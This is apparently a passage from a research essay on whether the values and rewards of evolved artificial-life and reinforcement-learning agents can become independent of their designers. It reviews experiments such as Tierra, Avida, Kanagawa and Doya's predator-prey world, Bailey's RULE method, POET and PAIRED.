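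The results mostly followed the setting. When Ray favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied. When he favoured long ones, lengths usually rose slowly and levelled off in the upper hundreds, though in one run they passed 23,000 instructions. The neutral setting was less predictable. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions.

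Even when the slicer favours neither large nor small programs, they still compete to copy themselves in less processor time. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that evolving programs became 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. One creature had evolved to copy three instructions instead of one on each pass through its copying loop, a technique human programmers also use. Ray suggested inserting pieces of ordinary software into the creatures so that evolution would make that software faster. A world that can be used to optimise software has a fairly definite criterion for selection, even though nobody wrote it as a score.

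Tierra also produced a simple form of cooperation. Some creatures of 61 instructions could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control of the processor back to it. Ray thought this cooperation evolved because it let the creatures be shorter. If so, the pressure to cooperate depended partly on how the slicer treated length, and a setting that favoured long programs might well have removed it.

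The parasites depended more on how the ancestor was written. In Ray's program, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marked the end of the whole program. Flipping a single bit turns the first pattern into the second. A creature with this mutation has an end marker in its middle, so it produces a child of only 45 instructions, with no copying routine. The child can still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine. Ray did not design the ancestor to have any evolutionary potential, but Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, argues that specific features of the system and the ancestor made parasites very easy for evolution to find. One such feature is the rule that lets creatures run each other's code, without which the 45-instruction child would have left no descendants.

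### Avida and the rewarded steps

The designers of an Avida experiment decide more openly what to encourage. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each population with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program that could copy itself but not perform any logic operation. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and the other 35 were blanks. The programs live on a grid, and each newborn replaces a neighbour or its own parent, so Avida needs no reaper. Each program receives processor time in proportion to its length, as in Tierra with a slicer power of 1.

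A program gets extra processor time by reading in strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the correct result of a logic operation. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine operations according to their difficulty, measured as the smallest number of "not-and" steps, n, that each requires. The first time a program performed an operation, its processor time was multiplied by 2^n. The multiplier ranged from 2 for the easiest operations to 32 for the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), which requires five steps and outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The rewards also multiply one another, so a program that performs all eight simpler operations gets 2^20, or about a million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none.

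Lenski and colleagues then changed which operations earned a reward:

| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs on average than those in the first row (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which EQU could have been built, so a population would have had to find the whole operation almost at once.

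No particular simpler operation was necessary for EQU to evolve. The middle row covers 36 sets of rewards, and at least one population evolved EQU under each set. If we divide the variance between design and seed as above, the design accounts for about 30% when we compare the first row with the last, and about 1% when we compare the first with the middle. The designers' decision to reward simpler steps at all was therefore decisive, but their exact list of rewards mattered rather little.

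Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps that lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never appeared without them. This is a good answer to the question of whether complex features can evolve, but it gives much less support to the hope that the outcome was independent of the designers, who chose to reward both the steps and EQU itself. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

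EQU is an ability, so a designer who rewards it has not given a program any values. But a designer could use the same method to reward sharing or obedience in stages.

### Sensors, world size and the strength of an attack

The grid world of Bejjani and colleagues has no rewards, so any selection criterion has to come from the world's physics and the agents' bodies, both of which the researchers varied.

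Bejjani and colleagues placed populations on a map with sea and a beach, and gave only some of them a compass. Agents need water, but those without a compass often wander inland, can't find their way back and die there, leaving their biomass on the sand. In one run on a 256 by 256 grid, almost all the biomass had moved ashore within 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at around step 185,000. In populations with a compass, some agents evolved to walk inland, eat what earlier generations had left and return to the sea. The researchers call this mining, and count it when the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

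| Grid | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs per cell is very few, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 runs on two of the grids. Mining began at about 35 times the rate in populations with a compass as in those without one, though the uncertainty is wide (14 to 89 times). It began at about six times the rate on the 512 grid as on the 128 grid, and extinction was about 25 times slower there. When they compared 4 large worlds with 64 small ones of the same total area, mining evolved in all the large worlds but only unreliably in the small ones. Bejjani and colleagues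 suggest that larger populations produce more mutations and are less likely to die out.

Sensors also changed how agents treated one another. On a 512 by 512 ocean map where agents could attack, those with vision spent about 1.5% of their actions attacking and killed 0.75 agents per attack. Agents without vision attacked three times as often, with about half the success. On the 128 by 128 map, however, three of the four blind populations attacked about as rarely as the sighted ones. The fourth died out, which distorted its average. The measured effect of blindness on aggression therefore depended on the size of the map.

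The experiment closest to the cautious and bold types varied the strength of an attack. At full strength, an attack takes ten health points and kills at once. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage, agents attacked considerably less often, each attack killed fewer victims, and the populations grew. Halving it again made less difference. Their explanation is that a weaker attack is less useful, so selection favours it less. Changing the damage setting therefore changed how often agents attacked each other, even though the setting did not specify how peaceful or aggressive they should be.

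Some other settings hardly mattered. Populations that started with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those that started with 8,192, because both soon approached the number the food could support. Mining also appeared in at least three of four runs across a roughly thirteenfold range of mutation rates. Outside that range populations could fail badly, and they died out at both the lowest and highest rates tested. Worlds with fewer initial patches of biomass produced mining less consistently. Mining therefore depends heavily on some design choices, but is independent of others over a fairly wide range.

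Bejjani and colleagues also found that repeating a run with the same seed did not reliably reproduce it. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over many steps. The formula V = f(d, s) therefore doesn't strictly hold for these runs, because it assumes that the same design and seed always give the same result. Comparisons between designs still work, because they use the spread of results over many runs.

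### Reproduction by threshold

A *minimal criterion* is a threshold that a candidate must pass to reproduce, and candidates that pass are not ranked against each other. This might seem to leave evolution more room than letting only the best survive. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) applied a minimal criterion to thousands of agents on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. An agent reproduces if it keeps its energy above a set level for a set time, and dies if its energy falls too low. Food spreads mainly from existing food, so agents that eat everything around them leave little to grow back.

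Two strategies evolved and persisted side by side. Some agents moved in long straight lines and ate whatever they came across. Others stayed beside a patch of food, ate sparingly and waited for it to spread. Hamon and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in a similar world, where reproduction depended on a fitness score and a single strategy took over. The earlier agents also had simpler networks, so the reproduction threshold may not fully explain the difference.

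To check whether the restraint was real, Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of the run and placed each one alone in small test worlds. They measured how often each agent ate during periods when it could see food. Nine of the 50, which they call sustainable foragers, ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the researchers allowed reproduction in the food-rich world, new agents appeared and average consumption rose at first, then fell again.

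A designer might well want this kind of restraint, though no one had asked for it. But b/h still ranks the agents despite the threshold, because they face the threshold repeatedly, and an agent that stays above it for most of its life will have more children than one that passes it once. The regrowth rule also matters, because an agent would gain far less by leaving food uneaten if new food appeared at random, regardless of how much was left.

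### Physics or preference?

Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that, beyond what had gone into the program, only the "physics and chemistry" of the creatures' universe was predefined. This defence is fair up to a point, because natural physics also selects. Animals that are careless near cliffs are more likely to die, and those that store food are more likely to survive a long winter, but we don't conclude that someone wanted animals to be careful or to store food. The formula b/h applies to any world where things are born and die, so the existence of a ranking isn't evidence that a designer had a view about what should come first.

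The population also supplies part of the ranking itself. As Taylor points out, when agents compete for limited resources, an agent's fitness changes as others are born and die. Tierra's parasites do well while hosts are common and fail when hosts are scarce. The bold and cautious types can show the effect in numbers. Suppose bold agents are dangerous mainly to one another, so that

bold type's death probability = 0.010 + 0.012 × bold share of the population

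When bold agents are rare, they average 2.4 offspring and spread. When they make up a sixth of the population, their death probability is 0.012 and they average 2.0 offspring, the same as cautious agents. If crowding cuts everyone's births by the same percentage, the population settles at one-sixth bold. The designer didn't tell the agents to be bold or cautious, and may never have considered a mixture of the two.

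The designer still chose the 0.012, and doubling it would halve the bold share to a twelfth. Unlike gravity, the number can also be changed after the designer sees the result. In these experiments, however, the designers seem to have chosen their settings for reasons that had little to do with values. Ray knew which lengths each slicer setting would favour, but he was studying how programs evolve. Bejjani and colleagues say they designed their resource rules to make survival slightly harder than collecting a single kind of food.

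Hamon and colleagues had to tune their settings to find a stable world, and even then three of five runs collapsed after several generations. A researcher can want a world that lasts long enough to study without having any view about how agents should behave. But where food grows mainly from other food, a population is more likely to last if its members leave some of it uneaten. So a researcher who discards the settings that lead to collapse will probably also discard the greediest populations.

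## Experiments in which agents evolve their own rewards

In the worlds described in the previous section, researchers had to infer an agent's values from its behavior. When agents inherit their reward functions, as in the simulation by Kanagawa and Doya, researchers can read those values from the inherited numbers, so these simulations provide the most direct evidence on how far evolved values depend on a designer's choices.

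### An inherited judge

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave every agent two small neural networks. The evaluation network uses what the agent senses to rate how good its situation is, as a single number. The action network uses the same information to pick a move. A child inherits starting weights for both networks, but only the action network changes as the agent learns. The learning rule makes a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises afterward, and less likely if it falls.

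An agent learns to approach things if its evaluation network gives high numbers near them. It will eat if those things are plants, but will probably leave few children if they are carnivores. Ackley and Littman wrote no fitness score, because an agent's health and energy determine whether it dies or reproduces.

However, Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network's inputs included the agent's own health and energy. A network with a positive weight on each of those two inputs would already evaluate the agent's situation adequately. Ackley and Littman didn't program their agents to value health and energy, but their choice of inputs made it easy for that value to evolve.

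The original publication left out many settings, including the learning rates, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) chose their own when they rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, a move uses 0.3 units of energy and reproduction requires 60. A plant supplies 100 units, the most an agent can hold, so eating one gives even a starving agent enough energy to reproduce. An attraction to plants is therefore probably one of the most useful preferences an agent can inherit.

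Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, stopping a trial when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. Populations that combined evolution with learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone. Agents that moved at random lasted 864. When the researchers replaced both networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, the average rose to 1,277. This change added about 200 steps, over three times as much as adding evolution to learning. These figures measure survival and don't show what the agents came to value. The 2,000-step cap also gives evolution rather little time.

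Batali and Grundy gave their agents a harder problem. Each world has 16 situations, each worth −1, 0 or +1, and an agent's fitness is the average worth of the situations it visits. The agent sees only the number of its current situation, written in binary. The selection procedure uses the situation's worth, but the agent never receives it, so its inherited evaluation network has to supply a substitute.

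The evolved evaluations were uneven substitutes for the true worth of situations. For one type of agent with 100 rounds of learning, the correlation between the two after 200 generations was just over 0.7 in one world and about 0.4 and 0.25 in the other two. A higher correlation would not always have been better, because some distortions made useful behaviour more likely, for example by encoding a strategy for reaching good situations.

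What agents inherit can also affect how accurate their values become. In another of Batali and Grundy's designs, agents choose actions with a network that predicts how the evaluation network will rate the result. When newborns started with random prediction networks instead of inherited ones, their evaluation networks evolved to be more accurate. These agents could not inherit good habits, so evolution could help them only by improving their evaluations. A designer who chooses whether agents inherit skills may therefore affect their values without changing the reward function.

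### Rewards that serve a designer's goal

A designer can write a fitness function and search for the reward function that best serves it, instead of leaving selection to a world's rules. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by testing every reward function in a predefined set. In some cases, the best reward function differed from the fitness function.

A small example shows why. Suppose an animal has to drink before it can eat, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats in its life. Each day it has a 1 in 10 chance of finding water by luck and, if it drinks, a 1 in 10 chance of then finding food. The first reward comes after 100 days on average if only eating is rewarded, but after about 10 days if drinking is rewarded too. If one success is enough to learn the way to water, the animal rewarded for drinking then drinks daily and finds food after about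 another 10 days, or 20 in all. In a 50-day life, an animal rewarded only for eating has about a 40% chance of ever eating, so the search will favour a reward for drinking, even though the fitness function counts only meals.

The advantage depends on how long the animal lives and how it learns. Over a life of 10,000 days, the 80 days it saves would hardly matter. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of reward as part of agent design, and argue that a good internal reward can make up for some of an agent's limitations. They describe the problem as selecting the agent's goals to "optimize the designer's goals".

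Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, show how strange such rewards can look. They set an agent three goals in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth: to win points, to lose points, and to keep each rally going. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle), so there were eight possible functions. At intervals, the procedure removed the reward function that served each goal worst and added new ones.

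| Goal | Reward when the ball is behind the opponent | Reward when it is in play | Reward when it is behind the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep rallies going | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward function that survived when the goal was to lose gave no reward at all. An agent that never receives a reward learns nothing, and in Pong such an agent loses almost every point. Several other reward functions did about as well, and the procedure broke ties at random. The reward function for long rallies is odd too, since it also rewards the agent for ending a rally by scoring.

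A person would probably not have written either of these rewards, as Muszyński and colleagues say of some of their results. Yet the agents have them because the rewards served a goal that Muszyński and colleagues had chosen. The rewards are unwritten in the sense used above, and partly unforeseen, but they reflect a designer's preference about as directly as a dog's friendliness reflects its breeder's. An evolved reward that differs from the fitness function is therefore poor evidence of independence from the designer.

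### Prey that fear predators, and prey that approach them

Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world is a better test because no such goal guides the selection of rewards. It starts with 150 prey and 10 predators, all discs in a walled square. Food appears at random places, normally one item every two steps. Each animal's reward is the weighted sum given earlier, with inherited weights on eating (w_eat), effort (w_act), nearness of prey (w_prey) and nearness of predators (w_pred).

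In the first generation the four weights are random numbers close to zero, so the animals are born nearly indifferent to everything. Most mutations are small, but a child occasionally differs a lot from its parent.

Selection works through energy. A prey animal gains one unit from each item of food, and a predator gains 60% of the energy of any prey it catches. Both lose energy by moving and by staying alive. At each step

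probability of giving birth = 0.001 / (1 + exp(ζ − β × energy))

which is almost zero at low energy and levels off at 1 in 1,000. Kanagawa and Doya set ζ and β so that prey need 20 to 30 units to reproduce and predators need 240 to 260. A typical catch yields 6 to 10 units, so a predator needs roughly 25 to 40 of them, and more once we count the energy it burns. An animal dies if its energy falls below zero. Otherwise its chance of dying rises with age and when it is short of energy. Selection therefore ranks the weights as b/h ranked the cautious and bold types above, by how well they teach an animal to stay fed and alive.

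Kanagawa and Doya ran this default world with five seeds for 10.24 million steps each, or about 500 generations of prey. The weight on eating became clearly positive in both species. The weight on movement also became positive in prey, but in predators it became positive in some runs and negative in others.

Fear of predators was less uniform. Negative values of w_pred came to dominate among the prey in three of the five runs, but positive values dominated in the other two, where most prey were born attracted to predators. Prey in those two runs also evolved a strong attraction to one another, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made individual avoidance less necessary. The predators in the same runs evolved almost no attraction to prey, which they may not have needed because the prey approached them.

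Even within a run, the prey did not all share the same values. In one of the runs where fear came to dominate, the prey split into two lineages at around 5 million steps. Members of one lineage were mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups, while members of the other were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The solitary lineage became the larger one only between 8 and 9 million steps. If Kanagawa and Doya had stopped at 8 million, they might well have counted this as a third run in which attraction dominated. The length of a run is also a design choice, which people usually base on how much computing time they have.

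Kanagawa and Doya then varied the food supply and the size of the predators' mouths, meaning the angle within which contact with prey counts as a catch. In one experiment, they replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls, and an animal lost 10 units of energy each time it collided with one.

| World | Runs kept | Prey's evolved response to the danger | Prey's evolved response to one another |
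|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 of 5 | Fear in 3 runs, attraction in 2 | Mostly attraction |
| Predators with large mouths | 5 of 6 | Stronger fear | Stronger attraction |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | About the same as the default | Aversion more common |
| More food | 5 of 13 | Mostly attraction | Aversion less common |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | 5 of 7 | Attraction in all 5 | Aversion |

Most people would expect the increase in fear, because larger mouths make predators more dangerous. The effects of scarcer food are harder to guess. It made prey more solitary, presumably because neighbours compete for food, but hardly changed their fear, perhaps because the average number of predators also fell from about 23 to 18.5. A designer who cut the food supply, hoping that a harder life would make prey more fearful, would mostly have made them more solitary.

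The oddest result is that animals evolved to like pitfalls in every run that Kanagawa and Doya kept. Food appeared at random but collected around the pitfalls, and an animal that went there could eat enough to make up for the damage. Some animals survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear may depend on a danger that hunts, kills and multiplies. The pitfalls did none of these things, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Nobody decided that the animals should like pitfalls, but a designer could probably have reversed the result by making a collision fatal.

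### Rewards revised by experience

Kanagawa and Doya's animals reproduce automatically when they have enough energy, so they need no desire to mate. In other worlds an agent has to choose to mate, and a reward that teaches it to stay fed may not be enough. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008), Griffioen, Smit and Eiben found that agents that learned from an energy-based reward lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers solved this by adding a reward for mating that was always positive.

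Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, also rewards reproduction, but lets the sizes of most rewards change from their starting values. The simulated animals, called Ents, eat plants, mate, exchange goods and pick up coins. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. The seven components of an Ent's reward are eating, offspring, pain, and changes in its holdings of four "currencies", one of which is coins. Bailey chose the starting weights by trial and error: 1 for offspring, 0.3 each for eating and coins, 0.1 each for the other three currencies, and −1 for pain.

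The weights change when an Ent has a child. Each mother inherits an expectation of how much reward an Ent of her age should have collected from each component. If she has collected more than expected from coins, her child gets a slightly higher weight on coins and a slightly higher expectation. If she has collected less, both go down. The same rule applies to every component except pain, whose weight never changes. Bailey calls the method RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

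To test RULE, the reward-updating method, Bailey steadily increased the supply of coins to well past 100 per ten seconds. In earlier runs with a constant supply, populations did well at up to 30 coins per ten seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents spent too much time collecting. In the new test, all 80 populations without reward updating died out, including those that could evolve genetically and keep learning. Of the 22 populations that used RULE without genetic evolution, 18 survived. Their reward weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, and they left many of the coins on the ground.

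The method works because mothers who pass on higher weights have fewer children on average. A mother passes on a higher weight when she happens to collect many coins, and collecting them leaves her less time to eat and mate.

Bailey then changed what the coins did. When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight on them rose to its maximum of 1, and the weight on eating fell below 0.15. When coins were a weak poison and their supply grew slowly, the weight on them fell to 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. All 12 died out when the poison was stronger and the supply grew faster. In another experiment, Ents started with almost no reward for coins and no experience of them. Their weight on coins stayed near zero when coins were useless but again rose to the maximum when coins were beneficial.

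Bailey wrote a reward for coins by hand so that the Ents would collect them, and later generations almost entirely dropped it. Bailey describes those generations as acting "against the will" of the initial population. This is about the best experimental support for the idea that agents can shed a value their designer gave them.

However, the Ents were not acting against Bailey's wishes. Bailey had decided in advance that RULE would count as a success only if populations survived the coins. Bailey wanted a population that gives up harmful rewards, and designed the update rule to produce one. Bailey cared less about coins than about having the Ents' values follow whatever helps them survive, which is still a preference about values.

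No Ent thought about its desire for coins and rejected it, either. An Ent keeps the weights it was born with, and the update rule applies to its children. The rule can also interact badly with other kinds of change. When Bailey combined RULE with genetic evolution and increased the coins at the faster rate, all 12 populations died out. Bailey suggests that some of the genetic variation weakened the populations before the rewards could adjust.

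### Chance, settings and the fixed list

The test for design dependence described earlier compares the effect of a design choice with the spread of results across seeds. By this test, the strongest support for independence comes from Kanagawa and Doya's default world, where fear dominated under three seeds and attraction under two, even though every setting was the same. Their choices made both outcomes possible, but don't explain why a particular run ended in attraction.

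The comparison with pitfalls shows how weak the evidence from five runs can be. Fear of the danger dominated in three of five runs with predators and in none of five with pitfalls. Scoring each run 1 for fear and 0 otherwise gives an overall average of 0.3, so

total variance = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

variance between designs = 0.3² = 0.09

Differences between the two worlds account for about 43% of the variance in whether a run produced fear. With only five runs per world, two identical worlds would show about 11% on average by chance. Fear appeared in three of five runs in one world and none in the other. Assigning the three fear results to the ten runs at random would produce a gap this large about once in six tries, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the worlds differ. With ten runs per world, the same fractions (six of ten against none) would occur by chance only about once in 90 tries.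 Fear of a predator and fear of a hole may also be different measurements.

The comparisons of mouth size and food have a related weakness. Kanagawa and Doya plotted the weights of all prey born after 9 million steps. That is many animals, but they come from only five runs per setting. Animals in one run share ancestors, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than a few dozen would. Larger mouths probably strengthen fear, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

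Kanagawa and Doya's choice of runs also affects their results. They tuned the rules of birth and death so that both species would last, and left out runs in which a population died out. In the excluded large-mouth run, the predators had evolved high weights on eating and on approaching prey just before they went extinct. In four of the five runs they kept, predators had a negative weight on eating, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint helped preserve the supply of prey. Excluding extinct runs is sensible for studying long-term evolution, but here it also removed a greedy population from the results. In the world with plentiful food, they kept 5 of 13 runs, so we don't know whether prey in a typical run would have evolved to like predators.

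Bailey's results depend much more on design and much less on chance. In the surviving populations that used RULE without genetic evolution, the final weight on useless coins was always between 0.03 and 0.06. In all 12 runs with beneficial coins, the final weight was 1. Anyone who knew what the coins did could have predicted the weight fairly accurately without knowing the seed.

The two sets of experiments therefore gave different results on how much chance matters. Part of the reason may be that a coin is useful or useless whatever other Ents do, while the best response to a predator depends on how other prey behave. An animal in a large group, for example, can safely be less afraid. When a value's usefulness depends on what others value, small early differences can lead runs to evolve different values. Neither paper tested this explanation.

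Both papers do fix in advance what agents can value, as did Ackley and Littman:

| Experiment | What an agent could value | Also fixed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman's world, as rebuilt | 28 inputs: the nearness of six kinds of cell in four directions, health, energy, being in a tree, and a constant | Four moves, energy prices, the learning rule, the form of both networks |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Eating, effort, nearness of prey, nearness of predators | The formula and its scaling, sensors, birth and death rules, limits on population |
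| Bailey | Eating, offspring, avoiding pain, four currencies | The weight on pain, starting weights, the maximum weight, available actions, the update rule |

The formula limits Kanagawa and Doya's prey to four kinds of value and only adds them together, so it can't make one value depend on another. A prey animal might benefit from wanting company when a predator is near and solitude when it is not, but w_prey is a single number, so it can't be positive in one situation and negative in the other. The animal can still learn to act differently in the two situations, because its network's inputs differ between them. The single-layer evaluation network in the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world has the same restriction.

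These lists limit evolution much as the list in the lottery example limited the draw, although selection, unlike a lottery, favours weights that help an agent survive. Designers seem to have chosen most of them for convenience, or to suit the question under study, more than from a view about what agents ought to value. Kanagawa and Doya say they based fear on nearness rather than smell or other signals because it was easy to implement. The list therefore strongly influences what evolves, but in their case it probably doesn't reflect a preference about values.

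Bailey acknowledges that RULE can update only existing components, and considers two remedies. One is to include extra components whose weights start near zero and can grow with experience, as happened with the beneficial coins. This works only for components the modeller thought to include. The other is a mechanism that detects new kinds of event and adds components for them, perhaps when an event is surprising enough. Bailey leaves open how to build it, and somebody would still have to define surprise and set the threshold.

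### Could learned features replace the list?

Neural networks learn their own features, so a reward function could in principle be a weighted sum of features that nobody has named. An agent with such a reward function might come to value a pattern of movement or an arrangement of objects that its designer had no word for.

Inheritance makes it harder to evolve a reward. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, every newborn starts with a random network and learns from scratch. Suppose its reward depended on the features inside that network. Feature 17 might respond to predators in a mother and to walls in her child, so the same inherited weight on that feature would make the mother fear predators and the child dislike walls. Selection couldn't build on that weight over generations, because its effect would change with each birth.

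One solution is to let children inherit the features as well. Batali and Grundy's evaluation networks have a hidden layer, so they can respond to combinations of inputs and not just to each input separately. In a richer world, a larger network of this kind could evolve features that nobody listed, but the search would be much harder. Muszyński and colleagues describe a version of their method in which the reward can change at any moment of the game, with no list of positions, but they used three positions to save computing time and make the results easier to understand. Researchers may keep using such lists to limit computation, even when they would prefer to do without them.

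Another solution is to train a network on a large body of data first and give every agent the same copy. Feature 17 would then mean the same thing in every generation. The list of features would be longer and nobody would have written it out, but people would still have influenced what is on it by choosing the data and the training method.

Evolution can even produce agents that learn without a reward signal. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) trained agents to move towards a target in ten steps. They rotated each agent's view of the target by a random angle, so the agent had to learn how its movements related to what it saw. At first the agents learned from a reward that was higher when they finished closer to the target. Evolution could also change how the connections in an agent's network responded to other information. The evolved agents learned about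 300 times faster than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and they no longer used the reward at all.

These agents have no reward weights to inspect and no list of things that can be rewarding. They still head for the target, because Arnold and colleagues made reaching it the task, and evolution favoured ways of learning that led there. The designers' goal is therefore built into how the agents learn instead of into a reward function.

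Learned features would therefore loosen the limit on what agents can value, but probably not remove it, because an agent builds its features from what it can sense in its world, and a designer still has to decide what that world contains. Without the list, it would also be harder to find out what the agents value. Kanagawa and Doya could identify fear from the sign of one number. With thousands of unnamed features, a researcher would have to place the agents in new situations and watch what they chose, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents.

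## Curricula and generated environments: who sets the tasks

Some training systems generate the mazes, obstacle courses or programming problems that an agent trains on, and change them as the agent improves. Researchers call the selection and order of these tasks a curriculum, and people used to write it by hand. When a program writes it instead, the designer may have less influence on what the agent comes to pursue, depending on what the program can change and who wrote the reward that the agent earns in each task.

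### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. The program keeps a growing list of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a walker on that course. It mutates existing courses to make new ones, trains each walker on its own course, and regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better there.

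POET can mutate a course once its walker scores at least 200 on it. The program then makes 512 mutated courses and keeps only those where the score falls between 50 and 300. This minimal criterion has an upper limit as well as a lower one because walkers learn little from courses that are too easy or too hard. POET gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones. When the list is full, at 20 courses in the main experiment, POET removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

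POET finds solutions that direct training misses. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three hard courses that POET had created and solved, with five runs per course. A walker needs a score of 230 to solve a course, but the best scores on the three were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of an obstacle. In another case, a detour that nobody had planned improved a walker that had settled into a crouching shuffle on flat ground. POET copied the walker to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to flat ground, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffle.

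However, Wang and colleagues rewarded every walker for the same thing:

reward per step = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor effort

A walker that falls gets −100 instead, and the run ends. The walkers trained from scratch stood still because stopping let them keep the reward they had earned, whereas a failed jump would lose them 100. POET can change the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground, up to limits that Wang and colleagues set. It can't give the walker a third leg or create a course that rewards walking backwards. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and argue that in a truly open-ended process the environments would have to change too, "including ultimately the reward function".

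### Choosing tasks by regret

The limits of 50 and 300 are numbers that a person had to choose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, do without them in a method called PAIRED. A generator builds mazes for two agents: the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and an antagonist, which serves as a comparison. The generator's reward is the protagonist's regret, estimated as

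regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Training pushes the generator and the antagonist to widen this gap, and the protagonist to narrow it. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes a long time:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
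| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator gets the most reward from the short detour, the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. A generator rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would get just as much by walling in the goal, which would teach the protagonist nothing. Once the protagonist handles the short detour as well as the antagonist does, regret there drops to zero and the long detour becomes the generator's best choice, so the mazes get harder without anyone writing a schedule.

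Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents whose generator only tried to make them fail reached it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never did. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

With PAIRED, the designer no longer chooses the layout or difficulty of each maze, but still supplies the grid, the possible moves and the reward for reaching the goal. The generator only places the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Regret is also measured in the designer's reward, so the generator is trained to produce mazes where the agent falls short of what the designer asked for. This probably ties the agent more closely to the designer's goal than a hand-written set of mazes would.

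### A vocabulary of goals

In XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, the goals vary as well. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built them from four relations (being near, being on, seeing and holding) and their negations. Applied to players, floors, and objects of four shapes and three colours, these give about 200 basic statements. A goal has up to three alternatives, each combining three statements, which allows more than 10^18 different goals. For example, an agent might satisfy a goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent. It earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied.

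A filter selects the games each agent trains on. The agent plays each proposed game ten times, and the filter accepts the game if the agent seldom scores very high and usually does better than a player who moves at random, and if the random player does badly. The filter's thresholds evolve during training. Agents that do better on a separate set of validation games replace weaker ones, and their thresholds are copied with small changes. The training games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although nobody had set the filter to favour either. The final agent earned some reward in every test game that people could solve.

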